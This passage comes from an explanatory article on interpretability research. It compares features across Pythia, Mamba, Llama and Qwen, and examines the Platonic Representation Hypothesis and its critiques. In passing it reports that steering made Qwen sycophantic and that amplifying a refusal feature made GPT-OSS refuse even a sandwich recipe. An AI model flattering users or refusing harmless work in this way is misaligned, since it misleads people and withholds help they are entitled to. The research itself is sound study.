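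The autoencoder needs only a vector as input, so it can be used on models with either attention or a recurrent state. In both Pythia, which uses attention, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent state, a running vector passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers can train autoencoders on this vector in each model and compare the resulting features.

### Matching Pythia's features with Mamba's

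The Pythia model has 12 layers and the Mamba model has 24, and both use a running vector of 768 numbers. Wang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the vector after each layer, with a dictionary of 24,576 features, 32 times the vector's length. The total was 294,912 features for Pythia and 589,824 for Mamba.

They then ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded how active every feature was at every token. For each Pythia feature *i*, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity rose and fell most closely with it:

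ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the lists of a million activations for Pythia feature *i* and Mamba feature *j*. If a Pythia feature is active on surnames and some Mamba feature is active on the same surnames, and to a proportionate degree, *ρᵢ* is close to 1.

The average best match was 0.74, and more than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95.

### Why the baselines matter most

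The score of 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing what the method would give for two models that are as alike as possible. Even that score is well below 1, because training an autoencoder is partly random. Wang and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. They matched Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different seed, and they matched the features from two sets of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

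| Comparison | What differs | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia, two sets of autoencoders | Autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythias | Autoencoder training, starting weights, order of the data | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | All of these, and the architecture | 0.74 |

Each row adds a source of variation to the row above. The Pythia–Mamba score falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, but changing the architecture accounts for only 0.02 of that. A shortfall of 0.19 appears even when both sets of features come from the same model, and changing the model's seed adds another 0.05.

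Averages could hide large differences that cancel out, so the researchers also calculated the difference between the two scores for each feature. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia. For 90 per cent, the difference lay between −0.22 and 0.14.

This is good evidence that these two architectures lead to similar features, but the figure of 0.02 is imprecise because it comes from a single pair of models. Another pair of seeds might have given a gap of 0.01 or 0.05. The search also somewhat favoured Mamba, because each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidates in Mamba and only 294,912 in the other Pythia, and the best match from a larger set tends to be closer. This advantage may be small, since features persist from layer to layer and many of the extra candidates are probably near-copies.

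The 0.81 reflects a limit of the method, which is that two autoencoders trained on identical activity do not produce identical dictionaries. A feature missing from a dictionary may therefore still be present in the model. A researcher who finds a feature for surnames in Pythia and none in Mamba should train another autoencoder on Mamba before concluding that the model lacks it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders recover only some of a model's features and may merge several into one. The missed features could differ more between architectures than the recovered ones.

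### Which features match best

Simple features also matched much more closely than complex ones, a difference that the average does not show. When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand, they found that features with correlations near 1 were mostly active on single tokens, such as a digit, a punctuation mark or a common prefix. Features for more abstract patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning.

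To check this impression, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate each feature's complexity based on the ten passages that activated it most. A feature for the token "(" would score 1, one for mentions of dogs in several languages or spellings would score 2, one for website addresses would score 3, and one for return statements in computer code would score 4. Features with higher ratings tended to have lower correlations, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythias.

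Two features can have the same meaning even if their correlation is low. For example, both may respond to return statements, but one more strongly in short functions and the other in long ones, which lowers the correlation. Wang and colleagues argue that subtracting the score for the two Pythias removes this effect, since the effect lowers both scores alike.

The subtraction shows that architecture isn't the main reason complex features match less well, but it can't establish that these features are universal. If a complex feature has equally moderate matches in another Pythia model and in Mamba, the evidence that it recurs in either model is only moderate.

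The best-matched features may be the least informative. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer, so they split text into the same tokens. Within each model, a given token always has the same starting vector, so a feature for that token could appear even if the model's weights were random. Comparing untrained models would show how much of the 0.74 comes from this alone, but the baselines did not include this comparison.

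Matched features also tended to occur at the same relative depth. A feature in layer *l* of Pythia's 12 layers most often had its match near layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24. In Trott's terms, the models correspond on the positional axis. He found less correspondence on that axis for 1-back heads in Transformers of different sizes. The match in depth is only approximate, since Mamba uses a larger share of its layers for simple features, and its first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three.

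The models in all of these comparisons, including both Pythias and Mamba, were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of books, web pages, code and other text. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, a recurrent design also trained on the Pile, and got slightly lower scores but much the same pattern. The gap of 0.02 is therefore an estimate of the effect of changing the architecture when the text stays the same. The features may match because any good model of English needs them, or because training on the Pile tends to produce them. Separating the two explanations would require models trained on different text.

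### The same features with different wiring

Wang and colleagues also examined induction in the same Mamba model. They gave it random sequences in which token A came before token B, and A later appeared again. They then used interchange interventions to find which parts of the model's activity its prediction of B depended on. Replacing the state in layer 17 reduced the model's score for B by between 8 and 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart, while replacing any other layer's state reduced it by no more than 2.2.

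The information about A and B entered that state through the short convolution, one token after B rather than at B itself as in a Transformer. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off-by-one" and don't know why Mamba works this way. They also observed it when the model completed sentences such as "Mark gave a computer to" with a name from earlier in the passage. Arora and colleagues later found the same delay in most of their small Mamba networks, so in this respect the small networks were a good guide to a model trained on ordinary text.

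Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm, though they note that this part of their comparison is qualitative. The feature scores do not reflect Mamba's delay in passing information between tokens. Two models can have closely matching features and still pass information between tokens differently, so someone who knew only the feature score of 0.74 could not have predicted where in the sequence to intervene on Mamba.

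### Whether matched features do the same job

A high correlation means that two features are active on the same tokens, but it doesn't establish that the two models use them for the same purpose. In a later paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues compared a 130-million-weight Mamba with GPT-2 Small. They report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5 per cent of features transferable between the architectures. They conclude that superficially similar features often encode different information.

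It is impossible to tell whether this directly contradicts Wang and colleagues, as it appears to, because the paper defines none of the three figures, which appear in two sentences of an appendix. "Activation similarity" could be a correlation between matched features or a comparison of whole vectors. "Transferable" might mean that a feature still works when researchers insert it into the other model, but the paper describes no such experiment. The same appendix also gives 78 per cent as both the consistency of Mamba's circuits across several kinds of text and the share of features preserved across Mamba models of different sizes. It does not explain how any of these numbers are related.

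The methods the paper does describe differ from those of the earlier study in ways that could matter. Mohan and colleagues state that their GPT-2 was trained on Wikitext-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on the Pile, so the two models differ in data as well as architecture. Their autoencoder also reduces 768 numbers to 230, whereas those of Wang and colleagues expanded 768 to 24,576. With only 230 units, each one probably has to combine many features, and a combination that suits one model may make no sense in another.

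In another experiment from the same paper, which is easier to interpret, Mohan and colleagues disrupted parts of each model's activity that they had linked to factual knowledge. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, for nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and record labels. Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine, by between 46 and 475 per cent, while GPT-2's rose for two and fell for seven. This suggests that Mamba concentrates what it needs to recall facts in fewer places than GPT-2 does. However, GPT-2 was worse than Mamba at predicting all nine kinds of fact before the disruption, so it may have had less knowledge to lose. The experiment also didn't test whether features that match across the models have matching effects.

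If "functional similarity" means roughly what its name suggests, both studies could be right. A feature in one model could be active on the same tokens as a feature in the other, even if later layers use the first and ignore the second. Wang and colleagues measured only activity, so their result does not rule this out. Until someone defines the measures and repeats the work, the 0.23 and the 5 per cent justify testing what matched features do, but are not evidence that they do different things.

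### Crosscoders and their bias towards sharing

Matching features after the fact requires a separate autoencoder for each model, each with its own random variation. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply the method to models that were not versions of each other.

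For each token, the crosscoder receives a vector from model A and a vector from model B. It scores every feature against both vectors, averages the two scores and keeps only the highest, about 200 per token. It then rebuilds both vectors from the same active features:

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢ · dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢ · dᵢᴮ

Each feature has a single activation *fᵢ* and two directions, one for each model. When the surname feature is active, for example, it adds its A direction to the first vector and its B direction to the second. Because each feature already has a direction in both models, there is no need to search for matching features.

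The catch is that the method favours shared features. Training reduces the sum of the two errors, and the number of features is limited. A feature that helps to rebuild both vectors reduces both errors, while a feature that exists only in A reduces one. To measure how far a feature belongs to model A, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means that the feature contributes equally to both models, and 1 means that it contributes only to model A. In a standard crosscoder trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

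Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance, reserving some features for A, some for B and leaving the rest shared. Their version rebuilds each model's vector from that model's own features and the shared ones, so a feature reserved for A has no direction in B. In their main experiments they reserved 5 per cent of the 131,072 features for each model.

They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which occurred in only one of two simulated models. The new version found more of these exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It usually produced more false positives as well. Some were shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. In every version, the exclusive concepts emerged later in training than the shared ones.

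Counting the shared features in a crosscoder does not measure how much two models have in common. The training objective inflates the number in the standard version, and researchers set the shared portion at 90 per cent in the divided version. Crosscoders are more useful for examining particular features, whether shared or exclusive to one model, and testing what they do.

### Moving a direction from Llama to Qwen

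Llama and Qwen use different tokenizers, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the shorter piece until both pieces covered the same text, then compared the vectors at the last token of each. This worked for 99.2 per cent of 1,000 sampled texts. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million such pairs of vectors from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots.

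To find out whether the shared features really correspond, they tried to translate a direction from one model into the other. Other researchers had developed a way of finding the direction in a model's activity that goes with a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Adding this direction to the activity while the model writes, which researchers call steering, makes its replies more sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the direction in Llama and translated it as follows:

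1. Find the shared features whose Llama directions are most similar to the sycophancy direction.
2. Look up the Qwen directions of the same features.
3. Average these, giving more weight to the features that were most similar in step 1.

Adding the resulting direction to Qwen's activity made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The direction's similarity to the crosscoder's closest single feature was only 0.38, where 1 means identical, so the crosscoder had not simply memorised a feature for sycophancy.

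Unlike a correlation, this test shows that a direction assembled from shared features has a similar effect in both models. The figures of Mohan and colleagues left this in doubt for Mamba and GPT-2. But the test concerns a broad trait of chatbot behaviour, and successfully translating a combination of features doesn't show that each feature has the same function in both models.

### Features found in only one model

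Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among the features reserved for Qwen. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen answer with something like propaganda, and suppressing it made the answer more truthful. They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

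To check that such features were exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a linear map, independently of the crosscoder, to convert one model's vectors into the other's. They passed each feature's direction through the map and steered both models, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. The political features all received the maximum score for exclusivity, meaning the converted directions did not reproduce the effect. In another test with 30 prompts, the Party feature had almost no effect on Llama, and the American feature had none on Qwen.

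Finding these features depended partly on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder from three seeds. The Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in two of the three runs. When the researchers reserved fewer features for each model, the two main features still appeared, but some of the narrower ones did not. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method as a first screening, followed by other tests.

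Calling the feature exclusive to Qwen means only that Qwen has a direction for the Party's positions that affects its behaviour and has no direct linear equivalent in Llama. Llama may still have the concept, and can presumably describe those positions well.

Although the paper describes these comparisons as cross-architecture, every model in them is a Transformer. The models differ in some design details, but much more in who made them, what text they learned from and how their developers then trained them to behave. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the exclusive features come from. However, a feature for American exceptionalism could easily come from differences in text or in training for conversation, and there is no reason to expect one from the number or arrangement of a Transformer's layers. Wang and colleagues changed the architecture, kept the text the same and found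 that most features still had good matches. Together the two studies suggest that training matters more than architecture for at least some features, but their models and methods are too different for a direct comparison.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the OpenAI model they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They found this feature without being told to look for it, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political features.

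In the DeepSeek model, the researchers again found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which they present as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek made this model by further training a version of Qwen3-8B. The feature may already have been in the original Qwen weights, in which case the second finding is not independent of the first.

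## Convergence between image and text models

Pythia, Mamba, Llama and Qwen all learned from text, so some of the features they share may reflect that text. A network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text have no training examples in common. If they still arrange their representations of the same things in similar ways, a quirk of one body of text can't explain the similarity, which more likely comes from something photographs and text share, such as the world they depict.

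### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing the scene both depend on the same events, so a model good enough at handling either should learn the structure of those events. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be learning about the objects.

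According to the hypothesis, models' representations should become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable, though present models may differ a good deal.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other. Of these, 61 were convolutional and 17 were Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as tokens. Models that solved many of 19 classification tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more. However, 49 of the 78 models had the same design and objective and differed in their training images, some of which were artificial. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of ability, data and architecture.

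### Two measures of similarity

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same *n* inputs and look at how each model relates the inputs to one another. They can't compare the models' vectors number by number, because the vectors may have different lengths and their coordinates have no common meaning.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the relations between all the inputs. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector and takes the dot product of every pair of inputs:

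Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̄) · (xⱼ − x̄)

Lᵢⱼ = (yᵢ − ȳ) · (yⱼ − ȳ)

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two models' vectors for input *i*. CKA measures how closely the two tables of dot products match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

It equals 1 if the tables are proportional.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap only considers each input's closest neighbours. If *Nᴬ(i)* and *Nᴮ(i)* are the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in models A and B, then

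overlap = (1/n) · Σ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

This is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that two models represent each of six words with a single number:

| Model | cat | dog | car | bus | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

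In both models, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog", of "car" is "bus" and of "apple" is "pear", so the overlap for *k* = 1 is perfect. But model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while model B puts the animals in the middle. When each word is represented by a single number, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two rows, which is only 0.26.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

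### The image–caption test

One comparison of image models with text models used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each image-caption pair, the researchers found the ten nearest images in the vision model's representations and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. They repeated this for every combination of layers and reported the highest score.

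The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Overlap was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, and fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification alone.

The highest score was about 0.16, so the models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

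All the models in this test, including the vision models, were Transformers, so the test can't show whether a convolutional or state-space model would fit the same trend.

### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, few representations are good enough for many tasks at once. Second, if there is a best representation for a common objective, a larger network is more likely to be able to approximate it, whatever its architecture. Third, networks have a bias towards simple solutions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. This bias would stop larger networks from using their extra capacity to fit the data in complicated ways that differ between networks.

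All three causes would make similarity increase with size, so a measurement error that also increases with size would look just like their effect.

The paper also contains a proof that convergence happens in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. A network receives two observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. Its best solution is to make the dot product of the two vectors equal, apart from a constant, to

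log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where *P(a, b)* is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. For example, if thunder and lightning each occur in one moment in 100, and both occur together in one in 200, the ratio is 50. Because each event has one picture and one word, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for words. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words would thus learn the same dot products, and their CKA would be 1.

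Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions led to greater overlap.

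"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also says that robotics has not shown the same convergence, and that networks built for one narrow purpose may not converge. It adds that researchers tend to favour human-like systems and designs that suit the available hardware, so some of the convergence may come from their choices and not from the world.

### Why unrelated data score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that both measures give positive scores to unrelated data. If two models have nothing in common, model B's *k* neighbours of an input are a random selection from the other *n* − 1 inputs. Each of model A's neighbours then has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among them, which is also the neighbour overlap expected by chance. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1023, or just under 0.01. The top score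 of 0.16 is about 16 times higher.

For CKA, the chance level also depends on the length of the vectors, known as the model's width. CKA can be written in terms of covariances, which measure how far two coordinates vary together across the inputs:

CKA = ‖C_xy‖² / (‖C_xx‖ · ‖C_yy‖)

*C_xy* is the table of covariances between one model's coordinates and the other's, *C_xx* and *C_yy* are the tables for each model with itself, and ‖C‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. Suppose that both models produce pure noise, with *d* independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1. The chance level follows in three steps:

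1. All *d*² covariances between the models are really zero, but estimates from *n* inputs are slightly off, with an average square of 1/(*n* − 1). Gröger and colleagues prove that the numerator is therefore *d*²/(*n* − 1) on average.
2. Within one model, the *d*(*d* − 1) covariances between different coordinates have the same average square. The *d* variances have an average square of 1 + 2/(*n* − 1). Together they add up to *d*(*n* + *d*)/(*n* − 1), which is roughly the denominator.
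3. Dividing the first result by the second gives *d*/(*n* + *d*).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 256 would score about 0.2, and two unrelated models of width 4,096 would score about 0.8, so the wider pair would wrongly appear far more similar.

Unlike independent noise, real activations have correlated coordinates, so most of their variation lies along relatively few directions and their effective dimension is lower than the width. For correlated noise, the same calculation gives the same formula with the effective dimension in place of *d*. If a model of width 4,096 had an effective dimension of 100, its chance level would be about 0.09 instead of 0.8. The bias can still matter in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared real vision models on 1,024 images and found that the chance level rose with the models' width (correlation 0.88).

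They also passed the same random inputs through unrelated networks with random weights, and CKA again rose with width. This bias may therefore explain part of the 0.864 that untrained language models scored in *Convergence Without Understanding*, though how much depends on the number of inputs and the models' effective dimension.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and a 32-layer model and a 24-layer model give 768. Suppose the models are unrelated and their scores vary independently around 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 144 scores would average about 0.126, and the highest of 768 about 0.132.

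Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real increase is smaller than it would be if the scores were independent. Deeper models still have more chances of a high score. In simulations where every layer contained only noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

They correct both biases with a procedure called null calibration:

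1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffled order in every layer.
3. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a few hundred times, and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. Report the calibrated score, max(0, (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*)).

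Shuffling breaks the link between images and captions but leaves each model's activations, width and number of layers unchanged. The shuffled scores therefore show how high the measure goes without any real correspondence. If two models have a CKA of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.25. An overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

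Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with how well the language models predicted text.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
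| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened greatly, while the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global measures largely disappears and only shared neighbourhoods remain. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. The two models of six words above would support the Aristotelian claim but not the Platonic one.

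In their tests, all 204 pairs of models scored significantly higher than shuffled data on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Image and text models therefore have some global similarity, but after calibration this similarity no longer increases steadily as language models improve.

The models also seem to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of very close items and is sensitive to the exact distances between them. After calibration, most pairs of models showed no significant similarity by this measure. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap when they replaced the images with videos, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend in overlap.

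### Larger pools of images

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger pools, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million from the web. They compared the vision model DINOv2, which learns from images alone, with a version of OpenLLaMA.

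The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with the original pool to 0.008 with 15 million pairs, and the overlap for a single neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours in the largest pool. But Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance is not enough, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

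They use cars to explain the fall. In a small pool, both models may match a car with the only other car there. In a large pool, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption naming the same make. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. Neighbours continued to overlap between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models as the pool grew, so a larger pool doesn't automatically reduce overlap.

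The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA stayed stable as the pool grew if the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the pool. In a pool of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours for each image. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They suggest that this also applies to the Aristotelian result. With ten neighbours among about 1,000 images, even a "local" measure picks up coarse categories.

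They also tested the prediction that better language models would match vision models more closely. In the original test, agreement levelled off for recent language models, and with a million images it rose much less for the older models too. This challenges the Platonic hypothesis more directly than the fall in overlap does, because the hypothesis is about what happens as models improve. However, Huh and colleagues allowed that agreement might stop rising at a limit set by the information that images and captions share. Wikipedia captions are often short, which could explain some of the levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tried richer captions, but these did not produce agreement on fine details.

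Real images also have many valid captions, and one caption can fit many images. Overlap fell when the researchers allowed several matches for each item. The original test used one caption per image, which made its data closer to the proof's idealised world than ordinary data is.

### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison between CKA and neighbour overlap mixes two differences. CKA is global and depends on numerical values, while overlap is local and depends only on which items are neighbours. The trend might have disappeared from CKA because it is global or because it relies on exact values.

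To find out, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and they chose the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. In model A of the example above, the tree joins cat to dog, dog to car, car to bus, bus to apple and apple to pear. In model B, it joins car to bus, bus to cat, cat to dog, dog to apple and apple to pear. The trees share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

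You and colleagues found that tree overlap, like neighbour overlap, generally increased with model size even after calibration. They then made both measures stricter, so that a shared link counted for less if its length differed between the models. A link twice as long in one model as in the other counted half at the most lenient setting and almost nothing at stricter ones. As the measures became stricter, the scores fell and the upward trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure.

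This supports the finding that models agree less on distances, but the evidence for global agreement is weaker. All three shared links in the example join nearest neighbours: cat and dog, car and bus, and apple and pear. Every spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so two models that agree on neighbours automatically share much of their trees. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links in vision and language models. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links increases with model size.

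### Whether calibration removes real agreement

Shi and colleagues also question the main evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the models' effective dimension, so if larger models have a higher effective dimension, calibration corrects their scores more.

An invented example shows how this could hide real agreement. Suppose a small language model's best layer reaches a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and a large language model's best layer reaches 0.55. The threshold for either layer alone is 0.20. But the large model also has a layer with a high effective dimension, where shuffled data often score 0.40. The threshold for the highest score is then 0.20 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one, so their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.25. The large model now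 appears less similar to the vision model, although its best layer has a higher score and the same chance level.

In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without any information about how well the models matched. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, instead of searching for the best pair, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that it remains open whether models converge globally.

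The table of correlations is consistent with their argument. CKA with the small-sample correction already accounts for most of the effect of width, yet its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Much of that drop may therefore come from the correction for choosing the best layers, which Shi and colleagues dispute.

Despite their objection, comparing the best of many scores with the best of many shuffled scores is a valid way to check whether a match is better than chance. But passing that test doesn't make the size of the calibrated score a fair measure for comparing small models with large ones. The LLaMA-1 family also has only four sizes, so both of its correlations depend on few language models. The paper appeared only in October 2026. For now, the evidence both for and against growth in global agreement is weak.

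Shi and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from treating different tests as tests of one claim. The strongest test requires two models to agree on all distances, which implies that they also agree on neighbours and on trees. Models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on the rest of the tree, or on the tree without agreeing on all the neighbours, so they can pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

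They interpret the results from larger pools the same way. If the number of neighbours stays at ten while the pool grows, the tenth neighbour gets closer, so the test becomes stricter. In their experiments, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the neighbours were a constant share of the pool, as Koepke and colleagues had found. Both groups report agreement on coarse structure. Whether that counts as convergence depends on what one wants to predict. It may be enough to predict that an untested vision model will place cats near dogs, but not which photograph of a cat it will place closest to another.

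### Alignment from shared attributes

None of these measures explains why models would agree on neighbours but not on distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each representation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute that the input has:

f(x) = Σ mₐ(x) · dₐ + noise

The sum runs over the attributes of *x*, *dₐ* is the model's direction for attribute *a*, and *mₐ(x)* is the weight the model gives it. A cat, for example, might have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet". The attributes belong to the input, so they are the same for every model, while the directions and weights vary between models.

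If a model represents different attributes in nearly perpendicular directions with little noise, two inputs that share many attributes will have a large dot product. Cats and dogs will therefore be neighbours in all such models. But one model may give "pet" twice the weight that another does, so the exact distances will differ. Gröger and colleagues reported this pattern, and Bangachev and colleagues prove that it follows from their assumptions.

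To test the idea, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on different models and compared the resulting features across images and text. The sparse features often agreed more than the original vectors did. The training forces autoencoders to produce sparse features, so finding them is not evidence that models represent the world this way. The increase in agreement is better evidence, because the training did not reward it. But agreement did not always increase, and where it did, the reason could be that the autoencoders discard some of the noise in each model.

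Two other results fit the proposal. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling the vectors to the same length consistently increased agreement, which suggests that some of the difference between models is a simple offset. Among text models, agreement was higher for common words than for rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to noise, because a model has fewer examples of rare words to learn from. The difference between common and rare words also implies that a similarity score depends partly on which inputs the researcher chooses.

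They doubt that the calculation for independent noise explains why wider models score higher on CKA, because real activations are highly structured. They propose that a wider model has more room to keep the directions for different attributes nearly perpendicular, so its similarity to other models really increases. They found that the directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, as this predicts. Their doubt affects the explanation of the bias more than the correction for it, because null calibration shuffles real activations and doesn't assume that they are independent noise. It could also be that some of the increase in CKA is real and some is due to chance.

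### What the representations are about

According to the Platonic hypothesis, models arrange inputs in similar ways and are converging on a model of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores can't support the second claim. Engineers call any internal encoding of an input a representation, but in philosophy a representation has to be about something, and correlation alone doesn't determine what it is about.

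They rely on what Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who also defended the special sciences, called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs whenever the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We would naturally say that the state represents dogs and that the animal has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light". If correlation determined what the state represents, it would represent that combination, and the animal could never be mistaken.

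One response is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On an influential version of this view, the function comes from evolution. An animal's internal state is about dogs, for example, because detecting dogs helped the animal's ancestors, even if other things can also trigger it. Neural networks have no ancestors of this kind, but Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that functions can also come from learning. If feedback has shaped an internal state so that it helps a system succeed, the state can be about something without any evolutionary history.

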